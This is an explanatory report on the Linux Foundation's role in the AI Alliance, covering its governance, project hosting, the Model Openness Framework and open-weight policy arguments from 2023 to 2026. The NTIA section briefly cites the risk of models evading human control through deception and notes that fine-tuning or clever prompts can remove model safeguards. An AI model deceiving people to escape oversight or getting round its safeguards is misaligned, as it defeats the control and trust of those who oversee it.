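# The Linux Foundation and the AI Alliance

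## The December 2023 launch and what the Linux Foundation joined

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and non-profits that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with 57 founding members, including themselves, and by 2026 it claimed more than 200. One of the founding members was the Linux Foundation, the US non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects. The Foundation is much older than the Alliance and has its own funders and AI arm, so much of what was later done in the name of open AI was the work of only one of the two organisations.

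### The Foundation, its money and its board

Open-source software comes under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Competing firms often rely on the same open-source program, and none of them wants a rival to own its name or decide who may contribute. The Linux Foundation holds such a project's name and assets and sets the rules, so that no single company controls the project. It also runs conferences and training courses. In an undated explainer, the Foundation says it has over 1,800 company members and supports about 1,000 projects.

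The Linux Foundation's revenue grew from $23 million in 2013 to $196 million in 2023, the year of the launch, according to tax filings on *The Linux Foundation*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profits. The Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecasts revenue of $311 million for 2025, including $133 million from membership fees and donations, $84 million from services to projects, $59 million from events and $30 million from training. Of the $285 million the Foundation planned to spend, only about $8 million was for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *An Open-Source Nonprofit's Growth and Executive Pay Raise Eyebrows*, Martineau's article for The Information, reports that some critics think the growth has led the Foundation away from its egalitarian roots.

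Companies also supply most of the directors. Under bylaws dated March 2024, three months after the launch, each Platinum member (the top class) appoints one director, up to a total of twenty, who must be an employee, officer or director of the company (Linux Foundation, 2024). Gold members, the next class down, together elect three. Non-profits and government bodies can join only as Associates, who have no vote. The 2025 annual report names 23 board members and lists 18 of them with a member company's name.

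The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6), the US tax code's category for tax-exempt business associations such as chambers of commerce and trade groups. A 501(c)(6) may lobby for its members' common interests without the limit placed on a 501(c)(3), the category for charities, including research and education bodies. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but gifts to a 501(c)(6) do not count as charitable. The Foundation's purpose under its bylaws, to support and protect Linux and other open-source technology, could also be a charity's, but ProPublica lists it under business leagues and notes that donations to it are not deductible. The law therefore left the Foundation free to argue about AI regulation in December 2023.

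Within the Linux Foundation, LF AI & Data acts as a neutral host for open-source AI and data software. In practice it is a sub-foundation with its own members and governing board, although its wiki describes it as a project of the Linux Foundation. In its annual report for 2024, LF AI & Data (2025) counted 67 hosted projects, 75 member organisations and more than 100,000 contributing developers. One of that year's projects was Unity Catalog, a data-management tool contributed by Databricks. Organisations join LF AI & Data separately from the parent Foundation, and it lists membership of the parent among the benefits.

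### Open weights and open-source AI

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has made the weights available for download, even if the training code and data stay private.

Open-source AI is a more demanding idea, carried over from software, that people should be free to use, study, change and share the system. For an ordinary program, the source code is enough to study and change it. A model's weights let a user train it further, but they do not show what it learned from, and nobody can rebuild the model from them. People disagree about how much code and data a developer has to publish before the term applies. The Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), a group concerned with digital scholarship, raised the problem when it passed on the news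 of the launch. CNI's *AI Alliance Launch Announcement* says the traditional understanding of open source is insufficient for AI because code, data and processes are so entangled in how developers build these systems.

Meta, which was at the centre of the dispute, described its Llama 2 model as open source. In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, published in Fortune on launch day, Lazzaro (2023) recalled that researchers had called that claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest" in the summer of 2023. Critics suspected Meta of openwashing, which means calling a product open while withholding the freedoms or materials the word implies.

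### What IBM and Meta launched

The AI Alliance published a founding list of 57 names with its launch announcement. About 25 are companies, ranging from large manufacturers and software firms (AMD, Dell, Intel, Oracle, Sony) to start-ups such as Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Eighteen are universities, including Yale, Tokyo and Imperial College London. The rest are mostly research institutes such as CERN, public agencies such as NASA and the US National Science Foundation, and non-profits. The Linux Foundation is one of the non-profits, along with NumFOCUS, which supports open-source scientific software, and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks.

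The list does not include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon or Anthropic. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), a news report in Fortune, described the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that the past year's conversation about AI had revolved around a very small number of institutions. He answered "You know who" when asked which ones he meant.

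The founders gave the alliance six objectives, here in shortened form:

1. Build benchmarks, evaluation standards and safety tools, and keep a catalogue of vetted ones.
2. Advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), including multilingual and scientific ones.
3. Strengthen the supply of AI accelerator chips by improving the software that they need.
4. Support AI skills and exploratory research, especially at universities.
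5. Produce material that informs the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks and about "precision regulation".
6. Start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe, open development.

Some of the six objectives suit particular members rather well. AMD, Intel and Cerebras make chips that compete with Nvidia's, and better shared software would make those chips easier to adopt. None of the objectives requires a member to release anything, whether weights, code or data. The AI Alliance still posted them almost word for word in June 2026.

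The fifth launch objective is the only one that mentions government, and it is about education. In February 2024 the AI Alliance announced its first two working groups, one on safety and trust tooling and the other on "AI Policy Advocacy". The second group's tasks included representing the open-source AI ecosystem before policymakers. Its topics included "regulation on applications", which suggests that by "precision regulation" the founders meant rules for particular uses of AI. Organisations that signed up in December therefore belonged to an alliance that was doing policy advocacy about two months later, though at launch it had promised only to inform.

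At launch, the founders said that member-driven working groups would cover all the main topics, and that the alliance would set up a governing board and a technical oversight committee to steer projects and write common standards. None of these bodies existed yet. Gil told Weiss that the details of governance were still unsettled and might lead to an external non-profit. (In 2025 the alliance incorporated as two non-profits with different tax statuses.) In the meantime, Lazzaro said, members would start projects and run them autonomously, and others could join as they saw fit. The Foundation therefore endorsed the alliance's aims and plans before there were any rules to accept.

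The alliance also had no agreed meaning of "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, told Lazzaro that he did not want to say the alliance had a view on the question. He wanted a working group to form one, and he suggested a framework with several levels of openness for releasing models. Levels make technical sense because a developer can publish weights without code, or code without data. Lazzaro offered a less generous reading, that a company that had failed the conventional test for open source was now helping to write a new one. The launch material is consistent with both readings. It counts somewhat against the founders that neither of the first two working groups was about the meaning of "open", which Lazzaro had reported as the alliance's first priority. In April 2024, LF AI & Data published its own scheme, the Model Openness Framework, which it presents as a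 remedy for misrepresentation of openness in generative AI.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in his launch statement that it is better when AI is developed openly, and that the alliance's shared tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". The remark seems reasonable, since a benchmark or a security tool is as useful to the maker of a closed model as to anyone else. It also means that Meta, one of the alliance's two founders, did not regard membership as a pledge to publish model weights. The AI Alliance still had the statement on its home page in November 2026.

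### What the Foundation offered

In the announcement, Jim Zemlin, the Foundation's executive director, called the alliance "another milestone" in making available "openly shareable software, data, and other assets" for transparent and trustworthy AI. He said that open collaboration and open governance were essential to this. He added that the Foundation, working with three of its sub-foundations, looked forward to taking part in the alliance and assisting it "by providing a neutral home for essential elements of the AI ecosystem".

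The neutral home is the only specific offer in Zemlin's statement, and providing one was already the Foundation's business. Even this offer was loosely worded. Zemlin offered a home for elements of "the AI ecosystem", which need not be projects that the alliance produces, and he did not offer to house the alliance itself. He named no project or sum of money. The National Science Foundation's director was more definite in the same announcement, saying that researchers would get the alliance's tools through a named federal pilot programme.

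Zemlin also did not mention lawmakers or take a position on regulation, including whether governments should leave open weights alone. Most of the other members' statements don't address regulation either, so the omission proves little by itself, but some members did mention policy or advocacy. The president of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wrote of advocating for policies that favour an open AI ecosystem. Yale's dean of engineering mentioned formulating policy, and the director of NumFOCUS, probably the founding member whose work most resembles the Foundation's, spoke of "support and advocacy for open-source AI". Zemlin's statement is not evidence that the Foundation endorsed the alliance's later policy work. Such evidence would have to come from the Foundation's own submissions and speeches.

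One plausible reason for the caution, although Zemlin did not give it, is that companies on both sides of the argument about open models fund the Foundation. As a neutral host it can offer hosting to all of them, but a campaign against closed models would set it against some of them. At the end of 2025 its board included people from Meta, Red Hat (an IBM subsidiary), Intel, Oracle and Sony, all founders of the alliance, as well as people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. LF AI & Data added Microsoft and Nvidia to its own board in 2024. These lists postdate the launch, so they do not show who was on either board when the Foundation decided to join. The Foundation's tax filing for 2023 does include Ben Maurer, who was Meta's director on the 2025 list.

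### Which body is the member

The launch list includes the Linux Foundation, but the three sub-foundations that Zemlin said would help did not join in their own names at the launch. These were LF AI & Data, which comes up only in his statement; the PyTorch Foundation, home of a widely used software library for building AI models; and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, home of Kubernetes, which runs software across large groups of machines. The alliance's announcement still drew on some of their standing by describing its members as champions of frameworks "including PyTorch" and Kubernetes.

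There is less evidence about later membership. In July 2026 the AI Alliance claimed more than 200 member organisations on the page for its trade association but displayed only ten, all of them companies. Neither the Linux Foundation nor LF AI & Data was among the ten, but the page was meant to recruit fee-paying businesses and showed few members, so this is not evidence that the Foundation had left. There is firm evidence that the Foundation, the parent organisation, was a founding member in December 2023. It is unclear whether it was still a member in July 2026, or whether LF AI & Data had joined separately by then.

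## The Foundation's offer to host open AI projects

The neutral home that Zemlin offered at the launch is a hosting service with written rules. LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, set the rules for AI projects. A company that moves a project there gives up the project's name and accounts, but its engineers can keep working on the code. Companies have brought the Foundation much AI software since 2023. The best-known pieces came from firms outside the AI Alliance, and there is no sign that any came from the alliance itself.

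### How a project moves in

LF AI & Data sorts its projects into three stages, called sandbox, incubation and graduated. LF AI & Data sets five conditions for the sandbox:

- The project uses a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which keeps the generally accepted list of open-source software licences.
- A member of LF AI & Data supports it.
- It fits the sub-foundation's mission.
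- Its owner accepts neutral ownership of assets such as the trademark, the web domain and the account on GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code.
- Anyone can take part in the technical work, whether or not they pay.

The donor files a request on GitHub, sends its slides to the staff five working days ahead, and presents the project to the Technical Advisory Council. If the council approves, LF AI & Data brings the project into its support programmes and announces its acceptance. The donor also hands over the standard assets listed in LF AI & Data's *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist*: the trademark, any existing website domain, any social media accounts and GitHub.

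After that, a technical steering committee oversees the code. Its members decide who may change the software and how, and they should meet in public and post minutes. The checklist requires the committee only for graduated projects, although LF AI & Data asks for one at the earlier incubation stage on another page.

The later stages test whether the project still depends on its donor. Incubation requires committers (people with the right to change the code) from at least two organisations, and graduation requires contributions from at least five. The sandbox has no such test, so a project there can have a neutral owner while one company still writes all of it.

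### Who pays and who votes

A separate governing board handles money. The basic arrangement dates from *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (2018), which the Linux Foundation adopted when LF AI & Data had a different name. Each premier member, the top class, appoints one director. General members elect one director for every ten members, up to three directors, and the technical council sends one. The board approves the budget and normally meets in private. The parent Foundation keeps final authority over the funds and takes a fee of 9% of the first million dollars each year and 6% of the rest.

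Premier membership costs $170,000 a year, or $150,000 for a company that already belongs to the parent Foundation, according to LF AI & Data. General members pay between $10,000 and $60,000 depending on their size, and approved non-profits pay nothing. Under LF AI & Data's election rules (2024), only candidates from premier members can be the board's chair or treasurer.

The 2018 charter also gives each premier member one vote on the technical council, along with one vote for each project that has earned a seat. The council alone decides which projects enter the sandbox, while both the council and the board vote on entry to the two higher stages. Each project's own charter covers only how that project is run.

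In May 2026 LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* page listed eight people, five of them from two corporate groups. One was from IBM and two were from its subsidiary Red Hat. The chair was from Huawei, and another was from Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei. ZTE, Databricks and Nvidia had one each. Not all eight necessarily vote, because the 2018 charter gives the head of the outreach committee, one of the two people from Red Hat, no vote in that role. The charter also limits any group of related companies to two representatives, but a handful of companies can still fill much of the board.

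### What the Foundation counts as an open model

The hosting rules were made for software, and an OSI licence fits code much better than it fits weights or training data. The Foundation's aims for models are clearest in the Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad of the Linux Foundation and Arnaud Le Hors of IBM helped create.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness, which people tend to confuse. Completeness is how much of the work behind a model the developer publishes, while openness is whether the licences let anyone use, change and pass on what is published. The framework grades completeness in three classes, each of which includes everything in the one below, but treats openness as yes or no.

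| Class | What the developer has to add | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card (intended uses and risks), data card (summary of the training data) | Use, alter and share the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting tools | Test many of the developer's claims |
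| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-preparation code, weights saved during training | Examine the whole process and try to reproduce it |

Every required component needs a suitable open licence, which for code means an OSI-approved one. For weights, White and colleagues prefer an open-data licence because they consider weights to be data, but they accept the software licences that most developers use. A component with a restrictive licence doesn't count. The only exception is training data, which Class I requires but which can have any licence or none, presumably because developers seldom own everything they train on.

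Suppose a developer publishes only a model's weights, under the licence that Meta wrote for Llama 2. White and colleagues do not regard that licence as open source, because it restricts how people may use the model. The weights therefore drop out of the count, nothing else is left, and the release gets no class. Switching to a standard open licence such as Apache 2.0 would make the weights count, but the release would still fail, since the other five components of Class III are missing. Once the developer adds those, it has a Class III model. (This is not a grade for Llama 2 itself, with which Meta published more than the weights.)

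The framework is strict about licences and fairly lenient about materials. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, counts only as "source-available" because its licence limits certain uses. Yet a company can earn the Class III label, "Open Model", while keeping all its training data and training code private. Anyone who thinks open-source AI has to include the data will find Class III too lenient. The framework has several levels of openness, as Raghavan suggested at the launch, but a model with a licence like Llama 2's doesn't qualify for any of them.

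Enforcement is weak because developers grade their own models using a web tool, and White and colleagues rely on others to dispute false claims.

### What companies brought

| Date | What arrived | Donor | Was the donor a founder of the AI Alliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Open Platform for Enterprise AI | Intel and partners | Intel was |
| April 2025 | Docling, Data Prep Kit, BeeAI | IBM | Yes |
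| December 2025 | Model Context Protocol, goose, AGENTS.md | Anthropic, Block, OpenAI | No |
| September 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | No |
| October 2026 | Open Responses, Agent Skills, OpenEnv, OpenSandbox | OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Alibaba | Only Hugging Face |

The projects in the first two rows went to LF AI & Data. The Open Platform for Enterprise AI is a set of components and designs for building business applications on generative AI. IBM's three projects are also tools for developers. Docling turns PDFs and other documents into text that language models can handle, Data Prep Kit cleans data for training, and BeeAI runs and combines AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

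IBM announced its gift in March 2025, before settling where the projects would go. Raghavan told FOSS Force (2025) that LF AI & Data was the likely home but that talks were continuing. The technical council had accepted all three projects by 29 April, according to the Linux Foundation's *AI Workflows Get New Open Source Tools to Advance Document Intelligence* (2025).

IBM was open about its partly commercial motives. Brad Topol, the IBM engineer who runs its open-source work, told Nicoud in *IBM contributes key open-source projects to Linux Foundation* that hosting was "like an insurance policy" for outside contributors, who need not fear a drastic change of licence. More contributors would improve software that IBM sells, since Docling helps power a Red Hat product and Data Prep Kit was starting to appear in IBM's own products. The arrangement seems to have held so far. The Linux Foundation's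 *LF AI & Data Foundation Launches DocLang Specification Working Group* (2026) reports that LF AI & Data set up a group in June 2026 to write an open document format that complements Docling, with backing from IBM, Red Hat and the software firm ABBYY.

IBM had been donating projects for years before these 2025 gifts, so the AI Alliance should not be credited with them. IBM already had nine projects at LF AI & Data when it became a premier member, according to an undated announcement by Haddad, then the sub-foundation's executive director. The announcement probably dates from 2023, because it mentions the recent release of watsonx, IBM's AI platform.

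The largest arrival had even less to do with the alliance. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed a sub-foundation for agent software, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), around three projects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, is a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Goose, from the payments company Block, is a framework for building agents, and AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, is a convention for giving coding agents instructions about a project. Zemlin said the Foundation was proud to be their "neutral home", a phrase he had used two years earlier at the alliance's launch.

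The Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members were Amazon (through its cloud business), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them had been on the alliance's founding list. IBM and Oracle joined one level down, as Gold members, and Hugging Face joined as a Silver member. By 24 February 2026 the foundation had 146 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Red Hat had joined by then, but Meta had not. In October the foundation took in four more projects, bringing its total to ten, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026).

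Almost everything in the table is software or a standard for use around models, and none of it is a leading model. A company can support these projects without supporting open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic could give away a protocol and a file format, and benefit from their wide adoption, while keeping the weights of their main models private. LF AI & Data has a programme for models, the Open Model Initiative, which it says entered a second phase in February 2026 with a focus on multimodal AI. But the Foundation has kept its promise mostly by hosting tools.

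### The alliance's own projects

The AI Alliance keeps its "Core" projects in its own GitHub organisation. Under LF AI & Data's rules, control of the project on GitHub is one of the first things a donor transfers, so these projects have not gone through the process the Foundation offered.

No alliance project appears to have moved to the Foundation by another route. IBM made the 2025 donation in its own name, and neither IBM nor the Foundation mentioned the alliance when announcing it. The same is true of the founding gifts to the Agentic AI Foundation. An unannounced transfer is possible but unlikely, because LF AI & Data's procedure ends with a public announcement.

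Nvidia's case makes the AI Alliance's position look more like a choice. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 and moved it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, so the Foundation was evidently willing to host a coalition as well as software. The AI Alliance had already set up its own non-profits by then.

### Whether paid seats weaken neutrality

Critics of the Linux Foundation have long objected that a body that sells board seats cannot be neutral. The argument intensified in 2016, when the parent Foundation stopped letting individual members elect directors. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reports that nine Platinum members, each paying $500,000 a year, supplied most of the board at the time. Datamation's *Is the Linux community under-represented in the Linux Foundation?* argues that allocating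 votes by financial contribution is foreign to open-source projects, where people expect egalitarian rules.

According to Linux Today's *Jim Zemlin Responds to Linux Foundation Governance Change Allegations*, Zemlin answered then that the ratio of corporate to community directors had not changed and that the board had voted to keep two individuals as directors. This answer does not address the loss of the election, which meant that a mainly corporate board now chose those directors instead of individuals.

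The Foundation's better reply is that the board does not control the code. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of corporate donations that draws on the Foundation's own account, describes LF AI & Data as separating business and technical governance. Developers keep technical control of their project, and the sub-foundation handles funding, marketing and licence compliance.

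That is a fair description of what happens inside a project, but it is less convincing about which projects are admitted and funded. As a premier member, IBM was entitled to a vote on the council that accepted its own three projects, and the 2018 charter does not bar members from voting on their own donations. When IBM announced the gift, Topol was also chairing the governing board, whose approval the projects would need to reach incubation.

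The Agentic AI Foundation ties technical decisions to payment more closely. Its Technical Committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and in February 2026 it consisted of one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* by David Nalley (2026), an Amazon employee who chairs the governing board. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page prices a Platinum place at $350,000, with a limit of eight and none available, and lists influence over "approval of new technical projects" among the benefits.

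Nalley counters that anyone can watch the committee's meetings and that members of every class can join the working groups. He also credits the neutral structure with MCP Apps, which OpenAI and Anthropic developed together and released in January 2026 as a shared standard for interactive displays inside chatbots. The two firms are direct rivals, so their collaboration is decent evidence that a neutral owner helps, but it is not conclusive, because OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it.

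The October 2026 intake gives some idea of how the committee uses its power. Two of the four new projects came from Hugging Face, a Silver member when the Agentic AI Foundation began, and Alibaba, which was not a member in February, so the Platinum companies were evidently not reserving the foundation for their own projects. The other two came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had seats on the committee in February. OpenAI's contribution, Open Responses, is a common format for the interfaces developers use to reach AI models, and OpenAI based it on its own interface.

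## Arguments to the US government for open model weights, 2024 to 2026

When the AI Alliance launched in 2023, Zemlin did not say whether governments should restrict open model weights. On 24 July 2026, the Linux Foundation signed an open letter in its own name urging the US government not to restrict them. The alliance had already made much the same case to several US agencies, and said in at least two of its comments that it was not speaking for any particular member.

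### The NTIA consultation

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and that did well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

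The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, ran the consultation. In February 2024 it asked about the benefits and risks of releasing weights. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, but the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362.

The AI Alliance submitted a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the alliance wanted any regulation to draw on independent research into how to assess the "marginal risks" of open models, and it wanted regulators to weigh those risks against wider access and economic growth. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton defined marginal risk in their own comment to NTIA, published by Stanford HAI (2024), as the extent to which open models increase risk compared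 with closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. For example, releasing the weights of a model that can explain how to make a poison adds little danger if a search engine turns up the same explanation, but a lot if the explanation is available nowhere else.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) explains why released weights worry people. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), then share the altered version. The developer can't take the weights back. Mistral, a French AI company, released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, for instance with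 cleverly worded prompts, but NTIA found that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommended in draft guidance that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. In a comment to NIST, the AI Alliance objected that this was inconsistent with the nature of open models, whose value comes largely from the absence of central control. It wanted NIST to assign responsibility for a risk to whoever can best reduce it, often the business that builds or runs an application. It gave the example of a model that summarises text. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, and the original developer cannot foresee every use.

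That works well for a business with customers and a legal address, but not for someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because the person best placed to prevent the misuse is then the one committing it. The alliance also pointed out that several of the risks on NIST's list had no established safety protocols yet, and it asked for research instead of duties that developers could not carry out. This request is fair to developers, but a missing protocol could equally be a reason to delay a release.

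NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government not restrict the weights of these models "at this time", but collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, including by limiting access. NTIA wanted to measure, among other things, how long open models take to match what the leading closed ones can do. It also admitted that if the government waited for evidence, signs of danger might appear only after developers had built or released the models.

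The AI Alliance welcomed the report and quoted the "at this time" passage. It did not claim to have caused the result, and there is no good evidence that it did. NTIA said it had relied largely on public feedback, but many other respondents took similar positions. Databricks argued that open weights should be allowed even for the most capable models, while EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, warned that restrictions would have major drawbacks and achieve comparatively little. The idea of marginal risk also predated the consultation. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, a Stanford-led policy brief had based its argument on it in December 2023.

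At least seven of the alliance's founding members, including IBM, Meta, Hugging Face and MLCommons, sent their own comments to the NTIA. No comment from the Linux Foundation or LF AI & Data has been found. Neither appears in the Open Source Initiative's summary of 31 responses from non-profits and companies, but those are less than a tenth of the total, so the Foundation may have filed a comment that went unnoticed.

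### The alliance's comment on the AI Action Plan

A year later the Trump administration asked for suggestions for a national AI Action Plan, and the AI Alliance (2025) replied on 14 March 2025. The alliance considered a formal definition of "open-source AI" premature, and used "open" for models whose weights are publicly available under a permissive licence that allows research and commercial use. It still used the term "open source models" when it asked the administration to prioritise government use of them.

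This is a much lower bar than White and colleagues set in the Model Openness Framework, which gives no class to weights released on their own. The alliance was also relaxed about licences, and in its statement on the NTIA report it had named Meta's Llama as an example of an open foundation model. In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter posted on the Open Source Initiative's website, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament complained that Meta barred people from using Llama to train other AI systems and made highly successful developers negotiate a special licence. They wanted the European Commission to rule that such models are not open source.

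The alliance argued on economic grounds that widespread use of foundation models would raise productivity, by 1.5% a year according to a Goldman Sachs estimate. It also argued that open models would increase competition, push down the prices of closed models, and let small firms adapt an existing model cheaply instead of paying to train their own.

The second and third points are plausible and concern openness, but the first is mostly about AI in general. Goldman's estimate assumes that businesses adopt generative AI widely over ten years, whether the models are open or closed. The same is true of the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion that the alliance quoted from the consulting firm McKinsey. Neither figure measures how much of the gain would be lost if the best models stayed closed. The alliance had asked regulators to count only the risk that open models add, so it should have applied the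 same standard to their benefits.

The alliance asked the administration to stop agencies from preferring proprietary models and to favour open ones in procurement "whenever feasible". It also wanted a permanent national computing resource for researchers and no export controls on open models. In response to security concerns, it argued that overly restrictive controls would hurt American companies without stopping hostile states from building their own AI. That may be true, but a state that can eventually build a model still saves time and money by downloading one. The alliance supported more work on evaluations and threat modelling, and joint testing by government and industry for national security.

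The alliance stated in the comment's first footnote that the comment was "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". The NIST comment has the same sentence. Such disclaimers are common in coalitions, and this one means that the Linux Foundation's membership is not evidence of whether it agreed with any of the comment's positions on export controls and procurement. The arrangement also benefited the alliance, which introduced itself to the government as a community of companies, universities and non-profits, and so gained authority from members who did not have to endorse anything it said.

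### California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

In California, the alliance was less careful about whom it spoke for. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety testing and a "full shutdown" capability for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Fortune (2024). The shutdown rule was a particular problem for open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that few people would build on a model that its maker might have to disable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that he had amended the bill so that key requirements covered only models "controlled by the developer".

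The AI Alliance raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and supported a veto while the bill awaited the governor's decision. It said the bill would place undue burdens on open-source development and increase reliance on proprietary systems. It did not say which provisions would do this, or mention Wiener's amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but he had also heard from many other opponents, including OpenAI and eight members of Congress.

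The alliance's statement has no disclaimer. It ends with "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns", which taken literally would include the Linux Foundation. But the "we" can't have meant every member. The only signature is the alliance's own, and its founding members included NASA and the National Science Foundation, federal agencies that are very unlikely to have lobbied a governor over a state bill. The Foundation itself has no known statement on SB 1047, and it did not sign the August 2024 letter in which Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face expressed concerns to Wiener (Mozilla, 2024).

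The Foundation doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the EU AI Act either. The act exempts developers of open models from two duties, drawing up technical documentation and supplying information to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. While the act was still a proposal, six organisations, including GitHub and Hugging Face but not the Foundation, argued for better treatment of open source in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. A general guide to the act for open-source developers appeared at the Linux Foundation, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, but helping people comply with a law is different from campaigning over it. It is unclear whether the AI Alliance took a position on the act.

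The Foundation did work on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and devices. Techzine calls the law's separate category for "stewards" of open-source software a major victory for the Foundation and its allies. That law directly affected the Foundation's main business of looking after other people's code. Rules for AI models affected the Foundation less directly, which may be why it left them to others for so long.

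### The letter of July 2026

The Foundation's silence ended soon after 16 July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American closed ones. ComplexDiscovery reports that within a week a White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and the Treasury secretary had raised the prospect of sanctions. Moonshot had already denied such accusations. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter with 25 signatories, including the Linux Foundation.

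The signatories made three economic arguments. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training one from scratch. They increase competition among model developers and also among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. And they protect customers from dependence on a single provider. The signatories then asked policymakers to do four things:

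- Expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.
- Invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.
- Avoid "premature restrictions on open models".
- Deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted measures, without sweeping limits on distillation.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It is a standard technique, but the White House had accused Moonshot of it two days earlier. The letter does not mention Moonshot or China.

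Besides signing, the Linux Foundation posted *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) on 27 July. In it, the Foundation repeated the economic arguments, asked policymakers to recognise open models as "defensive assets", and announced that it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, Nvidia's security group. This was the clear policy position that Zemlin had not given in 2023, and the Foundation took it without waiting for its funders to agree. Of the eight companies with Platinum seats at its Agentic AI Foundation, only Microsoft was among the first 25 signatories. Anthropic, another of the eight, never signed.

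### Who signed and what they stood to gain

Only six of the letter's first 25 signatories had been on the AI Alliance's 2023 launch list: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two leaders, were not on that list. Unlike the launch list, the first 25 signatories include no university or public agency. They are mostly technology companies and investors, with a few non-profits such as Mozilla.

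Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports, and there were 77 signatories by 28 July. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft (2026), which hosts a copy of the letter. They included more of the alliance's founders, such as AMD, Intel and Red Hat, but not the alliance itself. The letter therefore can't be treated as the alliance's position, just as the alliance's earlier comments can't be treated as the Foundation's.

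Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption could increase its sales. Meta and Mistral publish open weights, and the venture capital firms back start-ups that cannot afford the leading closed models. Critics also accused Anthropic of refusing to sign in order to protect its closed-model business. Financial interest is a weaker explanation for Google and OpenAI, which signed even though they depend on closed models too. Perhaps they signed because the letter committed them to so little, since a company can oppose "premature" restrictions without releasing anything or saying when a restriction would be timely.

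### The safety argument in 2026

The signatories conceded the main safety argument against open weights. "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", they wrote, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The Foundation conceded the same in its post, but did not mention the difficulty of reversing modified versions. The signatories replied that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

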